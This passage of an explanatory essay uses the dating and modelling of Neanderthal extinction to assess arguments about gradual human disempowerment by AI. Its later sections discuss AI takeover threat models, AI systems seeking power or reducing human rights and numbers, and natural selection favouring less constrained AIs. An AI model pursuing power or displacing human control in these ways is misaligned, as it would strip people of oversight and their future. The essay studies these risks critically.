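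### What the duration says about the cause

Knowing how long the overlap lasted can rule out causes that are much too fast or too slow. A single continent-wide disaster is a poor explanation, because Neanderthals disappeared from different regions thousands of years apart. The great eruption near Naples also came after most of them had gone.

Slow genetic dilution also fits the evidence badly. The Debrief describes a model by Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini in which small waves of modern human immigrants interbred with Neanderthals until almost all the Neanderthal DNA had been replaced. In the model this took 10,000 to 30,000 years, longer than any estimate of the European overlap that does not start at Mandrin. The late Neanderthals tested from Belgium and France also lack recent modern human ancestry, which counts against dilution.

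Many other causes fit a replacement over 2,000 to 4,000 years, including some that involve no competition. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 0.46 percent a year falls to one person after 2,000 years, with or without competitors. April Nowell, an archaeologist at the University of Victoria, told Live Science that a drop of only 1.5 percent in infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years. That would be enough only if the population was already small or shrinking, because in a large, stable population, 1.5 percent fewer survivors per generation would still leave about a third of the original number after 2,000 years.

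Flores (1997), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, calculated how large an advantage modern humans needed if the two populations competed for the same food and land. In the model, both have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined numbers rise. Neanderthals have a death rate β, and modern humans have a slightly lower one, qβ. (Flores writes s for q.) Crowding affects both populations equally, so it cancels out of their ratio:

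Neanderthals / modern humans = A × e^(−β(1 − q)t)

where A is the ratio at the start. The growth difference is therefore β(1 − q). Flores took an extinction time of 5,000 to 10,000 years from the chronology of the 1990s and assumed that people lived 30 to 40 years. This gave a q between 0.992 and 0.997, so a death rate less than 1 percent lower would have been enough.

That figure is too small, because Flores defined the extinction time as 1/(β(1 − q)). In that time the ratio falls only to 37 percent of its starting value, so two equal populations would end up at 27 to 73, far from extinction. In the same model, a change from 1:99 to 99:1 requires a death rate 3 to 7 percent lower if it takes 5,000 to 10,000 years, and 14 to 18 percent lower if it takes 2,000 years. The shorter modern chronology implies a much larger advantage, though that advantage could have been a higher birth rate instead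 of a lower death rate.

Flores also let modern humans spread across a landscape. Their front then advances into land occupied by Neanderthals at a speed of at least

v = 2 × √(D × β(1 − q))

where D measures how far people move. A growth difference of 0.23 percent a year, with people typically settling about 50 kilometres from their birthplace, gives a front that moves half a kilometre a year and covers 2,000 kilometres in 4,000 years. A difference four times as large, with people settling 25 kilometres away, gives exactly the same speed. The continental duration alone therefore cannot separate a population that reproduced faster from one that moved further.

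Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. They simulated a row of 100 bands, with 50 of Neanderthals on one side and 50 of modern humans on the other. When a band dies out, a copy of a neighbouring band takes its place. Territory can pass from one population to the other only at the border, where modern humans fill a vacant place with probability p.

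With p = 0.5, each population wins about half the runs by chance, and if a band lasts 20 years, replacement takes about 50,000 years. With p = 0.55, modern humans almost always win, and replacement takes about 10,000 years, the duration Shultz and colleagues assumed for the real replacement. By the same arithmetic, replacement in 4,000 years requires a p of about 0.63, and replacement in 2,000 years requires 0.75.

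Chance is therefore too slow for 100 bands, but the time it needs grows with the square of the number of bands, so a row of 20 would take only about 2,000 years. The duration of the overlap therefore cannot rule out chance in one small region. The outcome across many regions is better evidence. If a coin toss had decided each of ten separate regions, modern humans would have won all ten about once in a thousand times. Shultz and colleagues make a similar argument from the three populations that modern humans replaced: archaic Africans, Neanderthals, and the Denisovans of Asia. By chance alone, modern humans would have replaced all three one time in eight.

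In the simulations, chance alone makes the border wander back and forth, so Neanderthals should have pushed deep into modern human territory, even into Africa, before they vanished. Shultz and colleagues note that nobody has found Neanderthal fossils or tools there. They also cite the absence of Neanderthal DNA in sub-Saharan Africans, but that claim is out of date. According to Live Science, geneticists have found Neanderthal DNA in every modern human population they have studied, though people returning to Africa could have brought it there.

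A newer simulation suggests that the decline was uneven. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, by Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana B. Marín-Arroyo, published in *Science Advances* in November 2026, modelled bands of both populations across Europe. In the simulation, numbers rose and fell repeatedly, and the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even when they had no selective advantage. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* explains that modern humans occupied land where Neanderthals could otherwise have recovered after a crisis. If the decline was uneven, an average loss of 0.46 percent a year could combine centuries of stability with a few sudden collapses.

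In Rueda (2026), *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago. That 9,000-year range is the spread of end dates across many runs, not the time a single replacement took. In the model, the same process can finish thousands of years earlier or later, depending on the settings and on chance. The simulated food supply changes only in thousand-year steps, which are too coarse to link the loss of a valley's Neanderthals to one cold century.

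## What the case suggests about gradual displacement by AI

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the Neanderthals as a precedent because a more competitive population replaced them, apparently without anyone planning it. The dates support some of the lessons these writers draw much better than others.

### Who uses the comparison

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) observes that humans helped drive woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction. It adds that people have often harmed other species without meaning to, by putting their own goals first.

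Hendrycks and colleagues mention Neanderthals in only part of one sentence, within an argument about natural selection. They reason that competing companies adopt the AI systems that perform best, and that systems with fewer ethical constraints often perform better. For example, a system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. To show where this could lead, they imagine a new human species that does not die of old age, thinks 30 percent faster every year and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars. After 25 years, its members would think about 700 times faster than at the start. They suggest that AI could become like an invasive species.

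Others make the same argument without mentioning Neanderthals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found six speakers making seven versions of the claim that AI will make humans obsolete and replace them as the dominant species.

The Neanderthal case was debated in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), which examines when an AI system would have reason to try to take over the world. Matthew Barnett argued that even AIs with goals of their own would usually do better to gain power lawfully, by selling their services and saving the proceeds, because war is expensive and can fail, and other AIs would have reasons to resist. He also pointed out that everyone already lives among powerful people with different values, yet violent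 takeovers are much rarer than the usual argument for AI takeover would predict.

Erich Grunewald replied that a takeover need not be a single violent event, and that the same considerations had not saved the Neanderthals. Violence was risky for modern humans too, Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and no one person controlled all modern humans, who probably often fought one another. As further parallels, Grunewald suggested that AIs might compete with people for land and energy and might grow in number faster. But Grunewald called the analogy imperfect and only one of several reasons for concern.

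Grunewald is right that replacement doesn't require a decisive battle, since a small difference in births or deaths over 2,000 years would have been enough. But the claim that all of Barnett's arguments also apply to the Neanderthals is too strong, because Barnett's main argument depends on property, contracts and courts, which give an AI a peaceful way to achieve its goals. Nobody has found evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans shared such institutions.

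In response, Barnett granted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, but disputed the stronger claim that, unless the two share values, the more intelligent population will by default develop goals that lead to the other's extinction. The Neanderthal case cannot settle that dispute, because one extinction does not show what usually happens. Modern humans also replaced the Denisovans and archaic Africans, but the same population did the replacing in all three cases, so they are weak evidence about what would happen between other populations.

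The archaeology also shows almost nothing about what modern humans wanted. They could have replaced Neanderthals without having any goals about them. So even if Barnett is right that powerful AIs would not develop goals that lead to human extinction, people could still lose out to AIs in the way Grunewald describes.

### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They would lose influence step by step as AI replaced them in the economy, culture and government.

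They start from the premise that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people in order to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American economic output, and wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of it for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily. Even harmful ideologies have been limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

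If AI does the work, these checks weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and an ideology that AI systems spread can outlast the people it harms. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that does not. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

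Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues treat extinction as a possible end.

The paper's summary and its chapters on the economy and culture do not mention Neanderthals. They instead use the examples of cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence, and the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. The argument therefore does not depend on how Neanderthals disappeared. Its central step, in which human labour is no longer needed, also has no Neanderthal counterpart,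 because modern humans never relied on Neanderthal labour. The Neanderthal case is closest to the competition for land and energy in absolute disempowerment.

### Long coexistence as evidence of safety

By 43,000 years ago, modern humans had lived in Europe for more than 2,000 years without displacing the Neanderthals. About 3,000 years later, the Neanderthals were gone. A long period of coexistence therefore does not prove that the weaker population is safe.

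Past safety is still evidence about the size of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause human extinction, distinguishes avoiding extinction for a fixed period from avoiding it in the long run. A risk of 1 in 5,000 per year is negligible in any one year, but if it stays constant, it gives a 63 percent chance of extinction over 5,000 years. If the stronger population is also growing, the risk may rise, and past safety becomes a worse guide to the future.

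Grotte Mandrin in southern France is an even better example of why it is risky to rely on early experience. Neanderthals used the shelter for roughly 12,000 years after its first modern human settlers had gone, so anyone judging by the first 10,000 of those years would have concluded that modern humans had failed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual displacement by AI, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The Neanderthal case suggests that an interruption might only postpone the outcome, since Neanderthals disappeared even though several early modern human settlements in Europe apparently failed. But the replacement in Europe resumed because more people kept arriving from elsewhere, and nothing guarantees that stalled AI research will restart.

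The weakness of the coexistence argument is that it relies on continental dates, which do not show that close neighbours coexisted for long before one of them vanished. People and AI systems already share offices, schools and homes, so the relevant comparison is with Neanderthals and modern humans in the same valley. Nobody knows how long they lived side by side.

### Whether people would notice

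Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people could gradually become dependent on AI without realizing it. A slow decline would also have been very hard for Neanderthals to notice. If their population fell by 11 percent per generation, enough for replacement within about 2,000 years, a band of 20 would have had about 18 members a generation later. Chance differences in births and deaths could easily change a band that size by four or five people. The late Neanderthals of Belgium and France also show no sign of worsening inbreeding, so a population can look healthy fairly close to its end.

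But nobody knows whether the decline was that even. If modern humans replaced Neanderthals in each valley within a few decades, the people living there would have noticed, even though the Neanderthal population fell slowly across the continent as a whole. The case shows that a decline can be too slow to notice, but it doesn't establish that the Neanderthals' decline was.

People today can measure changes that Neanderthals could not. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects companies to freeze hiring while they wait for next year's better AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*. A freeze would affect first-time job seekers before people who already have jobs. The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment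 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

The gap shows how an average over a whole workforce can hide a large change in one part of it, just as a date range for a whole continent can hide the loss of Neanderthals from a single valley. Economists have measured the gap, which suggests that gradual displacement need not be invisible, although the gap alone does not prove that AI caused it.

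Political and cultural influence is harder to measure than employment. Duvenaud proposes tracking AI's influence, along with oversight and regulation, stronger ways for people to organise, and research into how to steer civilisation as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing displacement would be enough to stop it, because the firms and states best placed to act may be those that gain most from it. The Neanderthal record cannot provide evidence for or against this claim.

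### Refuges

Nautilus' *We Got Lucky as a Species* (2026) describes the caves of Gibraltar as some of the last refuges of the Neanderthals, who "went extinct some 25,000 years ago". That date relies on the disputed charcoal from Gorham's Cave. The best-supported candidate for a late refuge, Cueva Antón in southeastern Spain, dates to about 37,000 years ago.

If that date is right, Neanderthals in part of southern Spain outlived most others by about 3,000 years before they vanished too, but if it is wrong, there may have been no late refuge. The idea that refuges delayed extinction is therefore the least secure of the lessons from the chronology, though refuges certainly did not prevent it.

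The lesson for humans is less clear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that the collapse of civilisation is not extinction, even if billions die. An AI-driven process that devastated the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to eliminate all the survivors. Neanderthal refuges suggest one possible mechanism, in which small, isolated groups die out because they run out of partners or cannot survive another bad winter. But a surviving human population could be far larger than any Neanderthal refuge and know much more about farming, medicine and navigation.

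Using Neanderthals as the example also biases the answer, because a population that died out cannot be an example of a refuge that worked. Gorillas still live in reserves, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans entirely control their fate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the forum debate, worried that after a peaceful takeover, AI systems might decide that humans use too many resources, lawfully reduce people's rights and then their numbers, and keep a small population in something like a nature reserve. Such a reserve might prevent extinction, but it would not restore human control.

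### A disputed cause

The Neanderthals' extinction is a poor precedent for competition with AI if competition did not cause it, and specialists have proposed very different causes. Richard Klein of Stanford told Popular Science that it was "quite possible" that modern humans had exterminated the Neanderthals (*What Modern Humans Can Learn From The Neanderthals’ Extinction*). Clive Finlayson, who led the work at Gorham's Cave, considers long-term climate change more important (Discover, *Pruning the family tree*). The archaeologist Rebecca Wragg Sykes suspects a combination of unstable climate and competition (MPR News, *'Kindred' dismantles simplistic views of Neanderthals*, 2020).

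A combination of causes fits the evidence best. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* describes a model in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming modern humans grew numerous. The causes may also differ by region. Neanderthals seem to have left the north coast of Spain thousands of years before modern humans arrived, so nearby competitors cannot have pushed them out. Hendrycks and colleagues write only that humans "helped drive" the extinction, which the evidence supports reasonably well. Grunewald's claim that modern humans were largely responsible is plausible but less well supported.

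### Different speeds

Human births and migration set the speed of the Neanderthal replacement, and neither limits AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. The number of AIs could also grow faster than human populations did. If the number of AI workers per human worker rose by 30 percent a year, AI's share of all workers would go from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 35 years.

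Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better system, for example, may still have to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

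Hendrycks describes how fast AI could change, while Kapoor and colleagues describe how fast society would change in response. The pace of social change matters more for gradual disempowerment, which happens only as firms, governments and individuals hand over their work and decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform and more attention to society's resilience. Either way, the process would probably take years or decades, so the thousands of years in the Neanderthal case don't indicate how long people would have to respond.

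### Makers, dependants and descendants

People design, build and train AI systems, and they run the power stations and chip factories those systems need. This gives them a kind of control over AI that Neanderthals never had over modern humans, and it is the strongest objection to the comparison at present. The objection could weaken, because gradual disempowerment consists largely of handing such work over to AI.

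Humans also have a responsibility because they are the ones making the AIs. Barnett argued that a peaceful transfer of wealth and power to AIs would not be very bad in itself, particularly if they were as conscious and capable of happiness as people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that a world run by AI could turn out well, but compared AI developers to people looking after a nursery of babies who they know will become extremely influential. Such people should take more than usual care over the children's upbringing. Nobody can tell from the Neanderthal dates whether a particular successor would be a good one.

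Barnett also suggested that people's best hope of long-term survival might be to merge with AI, perhaps as Neanderthals merged with modern humans. Wragg Sykes similarly counts it as a form of evolutionary success for the Neanderthals that most living people descend from them. The comparison offers limited comfort, because merging preserved a small share of Neanderthal DNA but did not save the Neanderthals still living in Europe. People and AI also cannot interbreed, so "merging" would have to mean something else, such as connecting brains to computers.

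### Gradual overall, sudden locally

The archaeological record is also compatible with a sudden takeover, because a slow replacement across the continent can consist of quick local ones. People could therefore cite it in support of either sudden or gradual AI scenarios, depending on whether they look at a single valley or the whole continent.

AI scenarios have the same ambiguity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, so the term includes both a slow build-up and an abrupt end. In its example, AI spreads through the economy and takes over paid work until people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Average wages could decline over decades even though individual workers might lose their jobs suddenly.

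### Extinction theories as mirrors

The historian Peter Sahlins gives another reason for caution in *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror* (Popular Archeology, October 2026). He argues that people have long used Neanderthals to think about themselves, including their own violence and the threats to their survival. The traditional story, in which cleverer and better-armed newcomers conquer a primitive native population, resembles a colonial fable. In *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, Sahlins and Osborne (2026) argue that theories of the extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produces them.

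Older accounts give some support to this view. According to Nautilus' *Our Neanderthal Complex*, a 1933 guide from the Field Museum in Chicago described the part of the Neanderthal brain responsible for the "higher faculties" as not fully developed, and the image of the primitive savage influenced explanations of the extinction. Peeters and Zwart find that researchers still look for some minimal difference between modern humans and Neanderthals, even as new discoveries make one harder to identify. AI is already among the present-day concerns, and a Morning Star review introduces Ludovic Slimak's book *The Naked Neanderthal* through the questions AI raises about what it means to be human.

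Explaining why a theory appeals to people does not show that it is false. Modern humans may have outcompeted the Neanderthals, whether or not that theory suited a colonial age. But writers on AI risk circular reasoning. Someone worried about AI may favour the theory that a more capable rival quietly displaced the Neanderthals, and then cite their extinction as independent evidence that AI could do the same to us.

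Theories about intelligence are especially vulnerable to this problem, and Barnett considers the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak". Radiocarbon measurements are much less vulnerable, because people's fears do not affect the amount of carbon-14 in a bone. But calling a replacement that took 5,000 years "gradual" is an interpretation.
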